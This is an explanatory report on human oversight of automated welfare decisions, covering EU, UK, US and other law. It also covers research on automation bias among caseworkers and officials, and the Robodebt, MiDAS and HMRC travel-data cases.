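The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems and the organisations that make or use them. Its list of high-risk uses includes public authorities' use of AI to evaluate eligibility for essential public assistance, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim such assistance (artificialintelligenceact.eu). *Recital 58* gives the legislators' reasons, and names social security benefits among the services people need to take a full part in society (artificialintelligenceact.eu).

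The European Commission's *Essential Services* applies the listing to examples:

| Use | Commission's view |
|---|---|
| Recommending to a case handler whether to grant unemployment benefit | High-risk |
| Flagging applications for possible fraud, which a case handler then investigates | High-risk |
| Ranking applications for income support when staff are short | High-risk |
| Translating an application | Listed but exempt, as a narrow procedural task |
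| Summarising medical reports that the case handler must also review | Listed but exempt, for the same reason |
| Choosing which office handles an application | Not covered |

The second row matters most for human oversight. The Commission reasons that a flag can lead to scrutiny, delay, suspension or refusal, no matter who handles the case next. A caseworker's review may therefore take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR while the software stays on the high-risk list. The examples are the Commission's interpretation, and a court could disagree. McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* describes the Commission's guidelines on this part of the list as a draft open for consultation.

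Software that only executes rules written by people falls outside the Act, according to its recitals. Data protection law has no such limit. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) notes that a system does not have to use AI to fall under the British provisions.

For systems on the list, Article 14 requires providers, the organisations that develop them, to make effective human oversight possible. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, override a result and stop the system safely. Article 14 does not require a person to approve each benefit decision. It requires two competent people to separately confirm certain biometric identifications, but has no equivalent rule for stopping someone's benefits.

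The Act calls an agency that uses the system a deployer. *EU AI Act human oversight* cites Article 26, which requires deployers to ensure that overseers have competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell people that it is used in decisions about them. Article 27 requires a public body to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. The assessment must describe who is likely to be affected, what harm they could suffer, how people will oversee the system and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how to complain.

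*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) observes that there is still no clear standard for judging whether oversight is "effective", or whether a person understands a system's limits well enough.

These duties do not yet apply. In July 2026 the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), citing late technical standards and delays in setting up national supervision. The new date for uses such as benefits is 2 December 2027 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 14*). The Act as adopted in 2024 also gave public authorities until August 2030 to comply for systems already in use. Until the duties apply, claimants have to rely mainly on the GDPR, national law and human rights law.

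### What the SyRI court did and did not decide

Human rights law was enough to stop one Dutch system, *Systeem Risico Indicatie* (SyRI), which linked data from tax, welfare and other public bodies to select people for fraud investigations. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) describes how an information bureau replaced names with codes, compared the data with a secret risk model and restored the names in suspicious cases. The ministry then examined those cases itself. The state would not explain the model to parliament, and told the judges little that was not already in its published explanation of the law.

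Six organisations, including a trade union, sued, and in February 2020 the district court in The Hague held that the SyRI legislation breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. Agencies could draw on 17 broad categories of data, and no rule required them to tell people when they used the data or filed a risk report. The court could not verify that the intrusion was necessary. It also saw a risk of discrimination, because agencies had used SyRI only in poor neighbourhoods.

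The SyRI judgment is much narrower than people sometimes suggest when they cite it. The court accepted that the state had good reason to fight fraud with new technology, and it did not hold that automated fraud detection is unlawful. It found a risk of discrimination but did not find that anyone had suffered it. On Article 22 of the GDPR, it held only that a risk report had a significant effect on people, though not a legal one, and it left open whether SyRI made automated decisions within the meaning of the GDPR. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius therefore consider the judgment's immediate effects limited.

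Officials looked at the cases after the software had selected them, but the legislation still failed in court. An agency that meets every test of meaningful involvement can lose because it collects too much data or keeps its method secret.

### The United States

American law has no general equivalent of Article 22. It protects people mostly through procedure, and the level of protection depends on the benefit. People on welfare, unlike those on disability benefits, are entitled to a hearing before their payments stop. The Supreme Court set out what this involves in Goldberg v. Kelly (1970). The recipient must get notice with reasons and be able to speak, present evidence and question adverse witnesses. The official who decides must be impartial, must not have taken part in the decision under review, and must state the reasons for the decision and the evidence relied on.

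The Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act 1988 deals with errors like Hanne's more directly. When a covered comparison of computer records suggests that someone is not entitled to a federal benefit, an agency may not suspend, reduce or end payment until it has independently verified the information. It must also send the person its findings and allow time to contest them, normally 30 days if the programme sets no other period. Where income is involved, verification includes three points:

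- how much income there was
- whether the person actually had access to it
- when the person had it

The third point would probably have caught the back pay in October. But an agency's data integrity board can waive verification for limited kinds of information when it has high confidence in their accuracy. A fraud score built from an agency's own files may not count as a match at all. And Congress required "the agency" to verify without saying that a person must do it, so software might be able to verify some matches against a second database.

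The White House's Office of Management and Budget added rules for federal agencies in April 2025, in memorandum M-25-21. AI is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal or significant effect, whether or not a person oversees the system. Agencies must test such systems, assess their impact, monitor them, train the staff who use them and provide suitable human oversight. They must also offer timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. Agencies had a year to comply, and their chief AI officers can grant waivers. The memorandum applies to federal agencies' use of AI, so it does not directly cover a state's tool for checking SNAP claims, such as Michigan's.

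### Laws that allow full automation

Germany and Finland openly permit some decisions without a caseworker, and Canada decides by the level of impact.

| Country | When software may finish the decision | When a person must take part |
|---|---|---|
| Germany (social benefits) | No reason exists for an official to handle the individual case | When the case gives such a reason |
| Finland | The case needs no individual discretion, or an official has already exercised it | When discretion remains, and when the claimant seeks a review |
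| Canada (federal government) | The system is at impact level I or II | At levels III and IV, where a person makes the final decision |

German social law also requires the agency to consider relevant facts from the claimant that the automatic process would miss. If Hanne had written "October's pay includes wages owed since January" on a form, a German agency would have had to consider the note. The general German rule for other administrative decisions is stricter because it requires specific legal authority for automation and excludes discretionary decisions.

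Finland's rules on automated decisions date from May 2023. Officials must write the processing rules in advance, based on the law, so in practice a predictive score cannot be the ground for a decision. Claimants must normally be able to request a free review by an official. Finnish legislators accepted that nobody looks at some cases and concentrated on which cases those can be, which is quite different from testing whether human involvement is meaningful.

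Under Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, departments complete a questionnaire that rates a system's impact from level I (little impact, easily reversed) to level IV (very serious and irreversible). The Directive covers systems that support an official's decision as well as those that replace one. The weakness of this grading is that departments rate their own systems, including how easily the effects can be reversed.

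### Three invented cases

**A clerk confirms 200 flags a day.** Each confirmation ends an allowance. In a day of seven and a half hours, she has 2 minutes 15 seconds per flag, compared with the 20 minutes an officer takes over a whole file. At the agency's precision of 33%, about 134 of the 200 people flagged have correct claims. She is trained and may reject any flag, so she has authority and competence. But she probably lacks the information she needs to judge each flag, because she doesn't have time to read the payslips or phone an employer.

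If the reviewer confirms nearly everything, a European regulator or court would probably treat the decisions as solely automated. The safeguards would then apply in Britain, while in the EU the decisions would be unlawful without authorising legislation. The agency would also breach the American matching law unless somebody had already verified the income or a waiver applied. The number of flags, 200, does not settle the matter, because two minutes might be enough if every flag concerned two identical rent claims for the same month. No law discussed here sets a minimum review time, and whether reviewers with more time catch more errors is an empirical question.

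**An officer suspends payment because internal guidance requires it.** A suspension is temporary, but it can still be a significant decision. The ICO gives a freeze on a bank account as an example, and losing rent money is at least as serious. It is harder to say whether the officer's involvement is meaningful. Officials apply binding rules every day, and a decision is not automated just because the official making it must follow a rule. If the guidance told the officer to suspend payment when he was satisfied that someone had hidden a job, he would have to weigh evidence, and his involvement would count.

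Suppose instead that the guidance requires suspension whenever the score is above 0.70. Even if the official reads the whole file and is convinced that Hanne is entitled, he must suspend her payment. He has the competence, the information and perhaps the time to review her case, but no authority to change the outcome. The score determines the result, much as it did at the banks in SCHUFA. The agency could reply that the managers who wrote the guidance exercised human judgment. That reply looks weak, because they never considered Hanne's case and the regulator does not count designing a system as involvement in a decision. Hanne also has an argument under British administrative law, because a public body with discretion may not follow a policy so rigidly that it refuses to consider an exception.

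**A system only rejects incomplete forms.** This is the least certain of the three cases. The ICO considers that software applying a simple rule set by a person is not making a decision, and gives the example of a shop that accepts only certain payment cards. By that reasoning, a program that rejects forms with empty boxes is not making a decision either. But the ICO also treats refusing a benefit as a legal effect, and a claimant whose form is rejected can lose weeks of payments.

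Whether an automated rejection counts as a decision should depend on what "reject" means. A website that will not submit a form until the applicant enters her date of birth has probably made no decision about her. But a program that closes her claim, so that she loses her original application date, has changed her legal position. The case for calling this a decision is stronger if the program must determine whether a blurred image is a payslip, because it then evaluates evidence and can be wrong.

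The AI Act is no clearer. A check for empty boxes does not count as AI under the Act. A program that reads documents might be exempt as a narrow procedural tool, but in most of the Commission's examples of such tools, a case handler reviews the material, which nobody does here. In the United States, Hanne might have no right to a hearing if this were her first claim. Goldberg protects people already receiving welfare, and the Supreme Court has never settled whether applicants have the same protection.

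## Whether human reviewers catch machine errors

A reviewer can have all the authority, training, information and time that regulators require and still uphold a wrong flag. The evidence on how often this happens is mixed, partly because the experiments put people in very different situations.

### What review does to 7,250 flags

Suppose Hanne's agency sends every flag to an officer, who cuts or ends the award if he thinks the flag is right. The officers are fairly good at this, clearing 70% of the wrong flags and only 10% of the right ones.

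| | Right flags | Wrong flags | All flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer acts against the claimant | 2,160 | 1,455 | 3,615 |
| Officer clears the claim | 240 | 3,395 | 3,635 |
| Total | 2,400 | 4,850 | 7,250 |

Review spares 3,395 people compared with acting on every flag. But 1,455 people with correct claims still lose money, and they account for about 40% of adverse actions. Wrong flags outnumber right ones two to one, so officers penalise many people wrongly even if they uphold only a modest share of the wrong flags. Officers would have to clear about 95% of the wrong flags to cut wrongful adverse actions to 10% of the total while still upholding 2,160 right flags.

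Nobody reviews the 600 incorrect claims that the software missed, and officers clear another 240 by mistake, so the agency continues to pay 840 of its 3,000 incorrect claims.

### Sensitivity and bias

Two separate properties of a reviewer produce these numbers. Sensitivity is how well she can tell right flags from wrong ones. (In medicine the word often means the share of true cases a test finds, which is something else.) Bias towards acceptance is how readily she upholds flags of either kind. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study such judgments, has a measure for each:

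- sensitivity = *z*(*R*) − *z*(*W*)
- bias = −½ × (*z*(*R*) + *z*(*W*))

*R* is the share of right flags she upholds and *W* the share of wrong ones. The function *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 30% becomes −0.52. The officers at Hanne's agency therefore have a sensitivity of about 1.8 and a bias of about −0.4, where a negative number means that they lean towards upholding. Other reviewers could do very different things with the same flags:

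| Reviewers | Right flags upheld | Wrong flags upheld | People wrongly acted against | Incorrect claims cleared | Flags overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agency's officers | 90% | 30% | 1,455 | 240 | 50% |
| Same sensitivity, more cautious | 70% | 10% | 485 | 720 | 70% |
| Same sensitivity, more accepting | 96% | 50% | 2,425 | 85 | 35% |
| Tossing a coin | 50% | 50% | 2,425 | 1,200 | 50% |

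The first three groups are equally good at distinguishing correct flags from incorrect ones and differ only in how much evidence they require before acting. Moving from the first row to the second means that 970 fewer people are wrongly cut off, but 480 more incorrect claims stay in payment. The change is worthwhile if wrongly cutting someone off is at least half as bad as leaving an incorrect claim in payment. This is the same trade-off as in setting the threshold, except that here the officer makes it. Better evidence and more time can raise sensitivity, but an instruction to "be careful" probably only shifts the bias.

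Automation bias can affect review in two ways. An officer who trusts the software upholds more of its flags, both correct and mistaken, and he may also stop looking for the evidence that would let him tell them apart.

### What a wrong suggestion does to a caseworker

The experiment closest to benefits work is a randomised trial reported in *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles that help people apply for benefits. Each caseworker answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about California's version of SNAP, such as whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. A control group of 31 worked alone, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers fixed the suggestions in advance to control how many were wrong,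 from none to 21 of the 45.

On their own, caseworkers got 49% right. With suggestions they averaged 70%, and with the best chatbots 76%. Bad advice did a lot of damage, though. On the 35 questions that at least some people saw with a wrong suggestion, accuracy looked like this:

| Difficulty | Wrong suggestion | No suggestion | Right suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 30% | 75% | 85% |
| Medium | 22% | 54% | 79% |
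| Hard | 13% | 22% | 68% |

Only four of those questions were easy, so the top row is the least certain. Still, a fall from 75% to 30% is very large, and it means that many caseworkers who would have known the right answer abandoned it.

Caseworkers also rejected many of the chatbot's correct suggestions. When every suggestion was right, they still got about a third of the hard questions wrong. Both failures seem to come from difficulty judging the chatbot's accuracy, since caseworkers' estimates of it had almost no correlation (0.04) with its actual accuracy. They reported following about 70% of the suggestions, and their rate of agreement did not vary significantly with the chatbot's quality.

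The trial probably overstates how far a wrong flag would mislead a trained officer with time to check. The participants advise applicants and do not decide claims. They cover a dozen or more programmes, while agency staff specialise and have more training on SNAP. The researchers also asked participants not to look anything up, whereas an officer can open the file and phone an employer. The results may be more representative of an officer who has two minutes and only the information on the screen.

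*Helping the Helpers*, an evaluation of the chatbot that inspired the trial, found that caseworkers' use of the tool in their ordinary work tended to decline during a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles. An agency cannot assume that the gains in a one-off test will last.

### When people do catch the error

Staff at a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better at catching errors. They decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect the county should investigate, and since August 2016 their screens have shown a risk score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child would have to leave home was high enough, the software labelled the call a "mandatory screen-in", and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. The county later discovered that database queries had been returning zeros for some of the model's inputs, so staff had been looking at wrong scores.

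De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with staff's decisions, using records of 11,802 calls from before and after the launch. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of the calls that should have scored higher and only about 30% of the others. They seem to have chosen well, since more than half of the investigated calls in the first group led to services for the family, compared with 15% in the second.

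This is the best evidence that professionals can notice when a machine is wrong, and people often cite it in favour of human review. It is less encouraging about the kind of error that hurt Hanne, because staff corrected scores much less when they were too high. They investigated 66% of all calls labelled mandatory and 57% of those that had the label only because of the fault, though some of the mislabelled calls may have deserved an investigation for other reasons.

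The staff excelled at spotting serious cases with low scores, which they could do because they listened to every call. Officers at an agency that opens only flagged files have no chance to spot such cases.

Another limit is that a score counts as "wrong" here if it differs from what the model would have produced without the fault, and the fault-free score could itself have been wrong about the child. The errors were also not assigned at random. But trained people were making real decisions, which is true of very few of the experiments.

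*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) reports an online experiment in Switzerland in which 292 people, most of them students, predicted how American pupils had done in a maths test. Participants chose between recommendations from a statistical model and from another person, knowing that the two were equally accurate on average. Of the 292, 108 had to accept the recommendation they received, and 184 could adjust it. Those who could adjust a recommendation were less likely to do so when its error was large, and the changes they did make were smaller. Their adjustments made the predictions worse overall.

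The most likely reason for the conflict is that the two groups had different information. The students had the same nine facts about each pupil as the model, so they had no way to tell when a recommendation was badly wrong. The hotline staff had the caller's account and the county's records, including the correct values that the fault had turned into zeros. People seem able to correct a machine when they have information that it lacked or misread, but otherwise their changes mostly add random error.

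If that is right, it explains much of what happened to Hanne that year. The caseworker who cleared her in March had phoned her employer. In October he had only the tax record that had triggered the match, which put him in much the same position as the students.

### Following the machine when it suits

A reviewer may also accept a machine's output more readily when it fits what she already believes about a group of people. Public administration scholars Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc call this selective adherence. In three experiments in the Netherlands, they showed participants a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. They told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert.

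In the first experiment, with 605 people, and the second, with 904, participants followed the algorithm no more than they followed the expert. In the second, they were more willing to follow a negative prediction from either source when the teacher belonged to an ethnic minority that people often stereotype, a pattern called selective adherence. The 1,345 civil servants in the third experiment showed neither special deference to the algorithm nor selective adherence. That experiment took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. This explanation is plausible but hard to check, and alertness prompted by a scandal could fade.

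The Dutch finding of no automation bias is compatible with the Los Angeles trial, because the Dutch study compared algorithmic advice with human advice, while the trial compared it with no advice. Wrong advice from a colleague might have misled the Los Angeles caseworkers just as badly. The Swiss participants, however, followed the algorithm more closely than the person, although the two recommendations were almost identical, and this does conflict with the Dutch finding.

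*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* reports an experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre on whether human overseers prevent discrimination. The researchers had 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany choose between two applicants, twelve times each. Human resources staff chose whom to hire, and bankers chose whom to lend to. About a third decided without AI advice, another third saw advice from a "fair" model that did not use gender or nationality, and the rest saw advice from a "generic" model that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told participants which model their advice came from, and warned users of the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

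The warning did not change how often people took the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues report that participants followed it in 55% of cases, whether or not it was biased. Someone picking at random between two applicants would match the advice half the time, so participants were hardly rubber-stamping. But they did not filter out the bias. Under the fair model, their choices showed less gender bias, but nationality bias remained because they overrode the advice to suit their own preferences. EU Policy Lab (2025), a Commission summary of the study, concludes that human oversight may even perpetuate discrimination.

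The results from Allegheny County were again milder. After the county launched its screening tool, investigations of the highest-risk calls rose for both Black and white children, slightly more for white children. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign that selective overrides had widened the racial gap.

Benefits officers should have less room for preference than someone choosing between two job applicants, because they test one claim against a legal rule. They still have some room when they judge credibility, such as whether an employer's letter is genuine or a claimant's explanation for late wages is believable, and these judgments determine whether they correct a wrong flag.

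### Ben Green's argument against oversight rules

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology and public policy, goes further than saying that review often fails. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and concluded that such rules can do harm. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. Many policies let governments use algorithms in serious decisions on condition that a person oversees them.
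2. People mostly cannot do what this oversight requires of them.
3. The condition therefore leaves the algorithms' flaws in place.
4. An overseer's presence nevertheless makes a system look safe, and it lets the agency and the vendor avoid blame when something goes wrong.
5. Oversight rules therefore legitimise flawed systems instead of protecting people from them.

The second premise is too strong if it means that people never succeed. The hotline staff corrected many of the low scores, and the invented officers spare 3,395 people. The weaker claim that nobody should presume success without evidence fits the experiments well and is probably enough for the argument. Walter (2023) takes this position in a policy brief on the EU's AI Act, arguing that human overseers should have a role only where somebody has shown that they prevent harm in the case at hand.

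A defender of oversight could reply to the third premise that no safeguard is perfect, and that 1,455 wrongful actions are better than 4,850. Whether this reply works depends on what the agency would have done without human review, which seems to be the main point of disagreement and has to be settled for each system. If the agency would have acted on every flag, the officers prevent harm. If ministers would never have approved the software without a promise of human review, the promise is part of the reason those 1,455 people lost money. The older manual checks presumably had victims too, and a fair comparison would count them.

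There is less direct evidence for the fourth premise, but the Swiss experiment offers some. When participants had to accept the algorithm's output, 66% of their choices favoured it. Letting them adjust the output raised this share by seven percentage points and raised their confidence in their predictions from 41 to 48 out of 100, but did not make them more accurate. The participants were students, so it is a guess, though a reasonable one, that ministers and voters would react in the same way.

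Chiodo and colleagues warn that the human can become a scapegoat. They borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs responsibility so that a faulty system can carry on. An inquiry into Hanne's October decision would find the caseworker's name on it, but not the name of whoever forgot about back pay.

The conclusion fits Article 22 of the GDPR better than it fits the AI Act. An agency can avoid Article 22 by adding a reviewer, but the AI Act's other duties remain even when someone reviews the flag.

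Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that their form of oversight works, and win approval through a public process before they start. He does not propose removing people from the process. An agency can gather much of this evidence before its reviewers handle live cases by having officers decide closed cases with the new software's flags beside them. That effort seems reasonable for a system that can stop someone's income, but it would be excessive for one that only sorts the post.

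### Working conditions

Time matters most when reviewers can use it to find something out. Suppose an officer needs 3 minutes to uphold a flag and 20 to clear one, because clearing it takes a phone call and a written explanation. Her target is 40 files in a 7.5-hour day, and about 27 of the 40 flags are wrong. To finish all 40, she can clear at most 19. Even if she recognised every wrong flag immediately, she would have to uphold seven or eight of them a day to meet her target.

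The agency could lower the target. It could also remove the imbalance by requiring a written reason for upholding a flag as well as for clearing one. Overriding a flag will usually still take some extra effort. In Allegheny County, staff had to ask a supervisor before overriding, and they still declined to investigate about a third of the calls labelled mandatory. This suggests that moderate extra effort does not deter staff who are confident in their judgment, though it might deter newer staff.

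A related worry is that reviewers who have always worked with a score may be less able to spot its errors. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the hotline staff had learned to read the raw records before the score existed, and they ask whether people who started later would do as well. The problem could be worse in fraud screening. A new officer who opens only flagged files repeatedly sees irregular wages in claims that software has marked as suspicious, but never sees the thousands of unflagged claims with untidy payslips and nothing wrong. Deciding some ordinary claims from scratch each week would help new officers and keep longer-serving staff in practice.

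An explanation can make a recommendation more convincing without helping reviewers find its errors. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the screen explained each recommendation with plus and minus signs for factors such as age, education and income, but participants still did not filter out the generic model's bias. The hotline staff saw only a score, with no explanation. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that if the screen had listed the inputs, someone might have noticed the zeros, or staff might have trusted the summary and stopped opening the records.

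For Hanne, "high risk: income above declared amount" would be an explanation of the first sort. It is accurate and sounds like a finding, but it gives the officer nothing to check. "Tax record shows extra income paid in October; period of work unknown" would take no more space and would point him to the fact that matters. Gosciak and colleagues similarly suggest that chatbots could quote the policy word for word so that a motivated caseworker can verify the answer. They are more doubtful about warnings, which may also put people off good advice.

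The layout of the screen may matter too. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes a common design that shows the system's assessment first and gives the official two buttons, to validate or modify it. The researchers suspect that this anchors officials to the assessment, because they never have to state a judgment of their own. Asking them to record a provisional view before they see the assessment would avoid that, though it takes longer.

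### How an agency can measure its reviewers

Override rates are the easiest measure to obtain, and many agencies will have them already. On their own, they show very little about whether reviewers catch errors. Officers at Hanne's agency override 50% of flags. Flipping a coin for each flag would give about the same override rate, but the agency would wrongly act against 970 more people.

In the Los Angeles trial, real caseworkers also followed about the same share of suggestions whether the chatbot was excellent or mediocre, so a manager could not have learned from their agreement rate whether they were catching errors. Very high agreement can mislead as well. The same paper on AI errors cites prison officials in Catalonia who agreed with a reoffending tool 96.8% of the time, although only 18% of its positive predictions were correct. This may show poor oversight, but the 96.8% covers all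 assessments and the 18% only the positive ones. If 3 in 100 assessments predicted reoffending, the officials could have rejected all of those and still shown about 97% agreement.

Override rates can show changes over time. If they fall from 50% to 10% in a month when the software has not changed, something about the officers or their workload has. Override rates can also show differences between officers, provided the agency assigns files at random.

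To learn how often reviewers are *right*, an agency needs some independent idea of the truth. One way to get it is blind second review, in which another officer decides a random sample of flagged files without seeing the flag, the score or the first decision. The sample should include some unflagged files, or the second officer will know that every file he gets was suspicious. To estimate a 30% rate of upholding wrong flags to within five percentage points either way, the agency needs about

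1.96² × 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 323

wrong flags. Two-thirds of flags are wrong, so that means about 480 flagged files, or 160 hours of work at 20 minutes each. This is affordable for a whole team but not for every officer separately.

The second officers make mistakes too. If they are exactly as good as the first officers and their mistakes are independent, then judged against their decisions, the first officers will seem to uphold only 66% of correct flags, when the true figure is 90%. If both groups share a blind spot, such as back pay, both will seem more accurate than they are. The second officers therefore need more time and better evidence than the first, ideally including a call to the claimant.

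Known test cases avoid this problem. The agency takes old files whose correct answer it has established, for example on appeal, and mixes disguised copies into the normal queue. Some officers get a file with a flag and others get the same file without one. If officers find fault with 10% of correct claims when there is no flag and 30% when there is one, the flag accounts for the extra 20 percentage points. The Los Angeles trial used essentially this design, which is the only one of these measures that isolates automation bias.

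Test files are cases with a settled answer, which tend to be clearer than ordinary ones, so officers will probably do better on them than on the rest of their work. Staff should know that tests take place, even if they can't tell which files are tests. If managers punish individual mistakes, officers will soon be looking for the test cases instead of reviewing claims.

Both methods should report results by group, because an average can hide selective adherence. Suppose that half of the 4,850 wrong flags concern migrants, and that officers uphold 40% of those and 20% of the rest. The overall figure is still 30%, or 1,455 people, but 970 of them are migrants. Override rates for each group would not be enough to show selective adherence, since the software may also be less precise for one group, and a careful officer ought to override it more often there.

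## What happened when human checks were removed

Hanne's agency can measure its reviewers' performance because officers still look at every flag before anyone loses money. Three public bodies dropped such a check or moved it later in the process. In Australia and Michigan, software then raised debts and made fraud findings on its own. In the United Kingdom, staff still made every decision but no longer started from the payroll records that would have exposed many of the mistakes.

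### Robodebt

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services ran in several versions between 2015 and 2019 to recover overpaid benefits, mainly from people who had been unemployed or studying. The department had long compared the income people declared with tax records. An officer would look into a mismatch and could ask the employer for payslips before deciding whether the person owed anything. The department handled roughly 20,000 such cases a year, but soon after it moved the work online in 2016, it was starting about 20,000 a week.

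The department had needed officers because the two records covered different periods. Entitlement depended on income in each fortnight, while the tax record gave a total for a longer period, often a whole year. As a shortcut, the department averaged the income, dividing the total equally between the fortnights.

Suppose a kitchen hand earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, then loses his job and claims benefit from January to June. To keep the sums simple, suppose the benefit is A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar he earns above A$100 in that fortnight. He truthfully reports no income while claiming. His tax record shows A$26,000 for the year.

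| Per fortnight | July to December | January to June |
|---|---|---|
| What he earned | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| What averaging says he earned | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit he received | none claimed | A$500 |
| Benefit due according to averaging | not relevant | A$50 |

Averaging produces an apparent overpayment of A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,850 in total, although he owes nothing. The method works for someone whose pay never changes, but people who claim unemployment benefit for part of a year have usually had a change in pay.

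Averaging can also hide a real overpayment. Someone on benefit all year who secretly earns A$200 every other fortnight is overpaid A$650. Her average income is A$100 a fortnight, which is within the free allowance, so the calculation shows no debt.

The department wrote to people about the mismatch and asked them to confirm or correct their income online. If they did not reply, or could not find payslips that were sometimes more than five years old, the system averaged their income and raised a debt without an officer reviewing the case. The department could still have demanded records from employers, but it instead required recipients to prove that they did not owe the money, which reversed the usual burden of proof.

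Officials developed the proposal and ministers approved it in 2015. Government lawyers had advised in late 2014 that using averages in this way did not fit the legislation, yet the proposal that went to cabinet said that no change in the law was necessary. The software was only part of the problem. In the scheme's first year, before the online system, staff worked through the cases themselves and also averaged the income of people who did not supply other evidence.

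Complaints and press reports had made the false debts public by early 2017. That spring the Commonwealth Ombudsman criticised how the department communicated with people but did not declare the scheme unlawful. Tribunal members began to set aside individual debts, and some said that averaging could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal against those decisions, so no court had to rule on averaging, and the department kept using the method for everyone else. After more than two years of individual appeals, the scheme collapsed in November 2019, when a legal aid office brought a test case for Deanna Amato and the government conceded that her debt had no proper basis.

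According to the Federal Court, the government had claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected A$751 million. Every debt based on averaging alone was invalid, but some of those people had probably been overpaid. These figures do not give an error rate because nobody worked out what each person actually owed.

A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in July 2023. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", and heard from the families of people who had killed themselves after receiving debts. It calculated that the scheme cost the government about A$565 million more than it saved. The government began refunding the money in 2020 and agreed that year to pay A$112 million to settle a class action. Lawyers later reopened the case using evidence from the commission, and in September 2025 the government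 agreed to pay another A$475 million, subject to court approval.

### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment insurance agency used software to decide whether people had committed fraud, as well as to raise debts. It introduced the software, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), in October 2013 to replace an old mainframe, and cut its staff by about a third around the same time.

Part of MiDAS worked much like Robodebt. Employers reported wages quarterly, and the software could spread them evenly over 13 weeks. Someone who earned $7,800 in the first seven weeks of a quarter and then lost her job would appear to have earned $600 every week, including the six weeks when she claimed benefits and correctly reported no pay.

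The system then sent her a standard questionnaire, often through an online account she no longer had reason to open. It asked whether she had intentionally given false information. If she did not answer within about ten days, or the system judged her answer unsatisfactory, it could issue a fraud finding. The agency could then demand the benefit back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and take the money from her wages or tax refund.

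A mismatch in wages can suggest an overpayment, but it shows very little about intent. A person who reads the file may find that the claimant misunderstood a question or that a payslip was late. MiDAS decided some cases without this human review, but still applied the penalties that the law reserves for deliberate fraud.

Claimants, their lawyers and local reporters exposed the problem. A group of claimants sued in federal court in April 2015, and the agency stopped issuing fully automated fraud findings later that year. It then reviewed 22,427 fraud findings that the software had made without human involvement and found that 20,965 of them, the often quoted 93%, did not involve fraud.

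The denominator is fraud findings made by software alone. It is not all unemployment claims, or all the decisions MiDAS made. The finding that someone did not commit fraud also leaves open whether she received too much by honest mistake, so 93% is not the share of people who owed nothing. A larger review, finished in 2017, gave lower figures:

| How the agency reached the fraud finding | Findings reviewed | Share that was wrong |
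|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |
| All | 62,784 | about 70% |

A person took part in about 9,900 wrong accusations of fraud. Findings with human involvement were wrong about half as often as the others, which is some evidence that review helps. But the agency had not assigned cases to staff at random, so staff may have received the ones with better evidence.

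The agency had refunded about $21 million by the time the larger review ended. In October 2022 the state agreed to pay another $20 million to settle a separate class action. A few months earlier, Michigan's highest court had ruled that claimants could seek damages for the breach of their constitutional right to due process.

### Child Benefit and the travel records

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. A parent can claim for a newborn and hear nothing more from HMRC until the child turns 16. Someone who moves abroad without reporting it can therefore keep receiving money for years. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes how HMRC tried to find these people using Home Office air travel records.

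HMRC knew the records were imperfect. Airlines send passengers' details before departure, so the data included people who had booked a flight but never boarded. A parent who flew to Spain and came home by ferry also appeared in the data as having left and not returned. The Home Office advised HMRC to treat a match as a reason for further enquiries, not as proof of where someone lived.

In the pilot, which ran from March to December 2024, the Home Office looked for absences of at least 12 weeks among 200,000 randomly chosen claimants. Experienced compliance staff then searched payroll records from Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system through which employers deduct income tax. If a claimant still had a job in the UK, staff dropped the case without telling the family. HMRC immediately suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 claimants and asked them to prove that they lived in the country.

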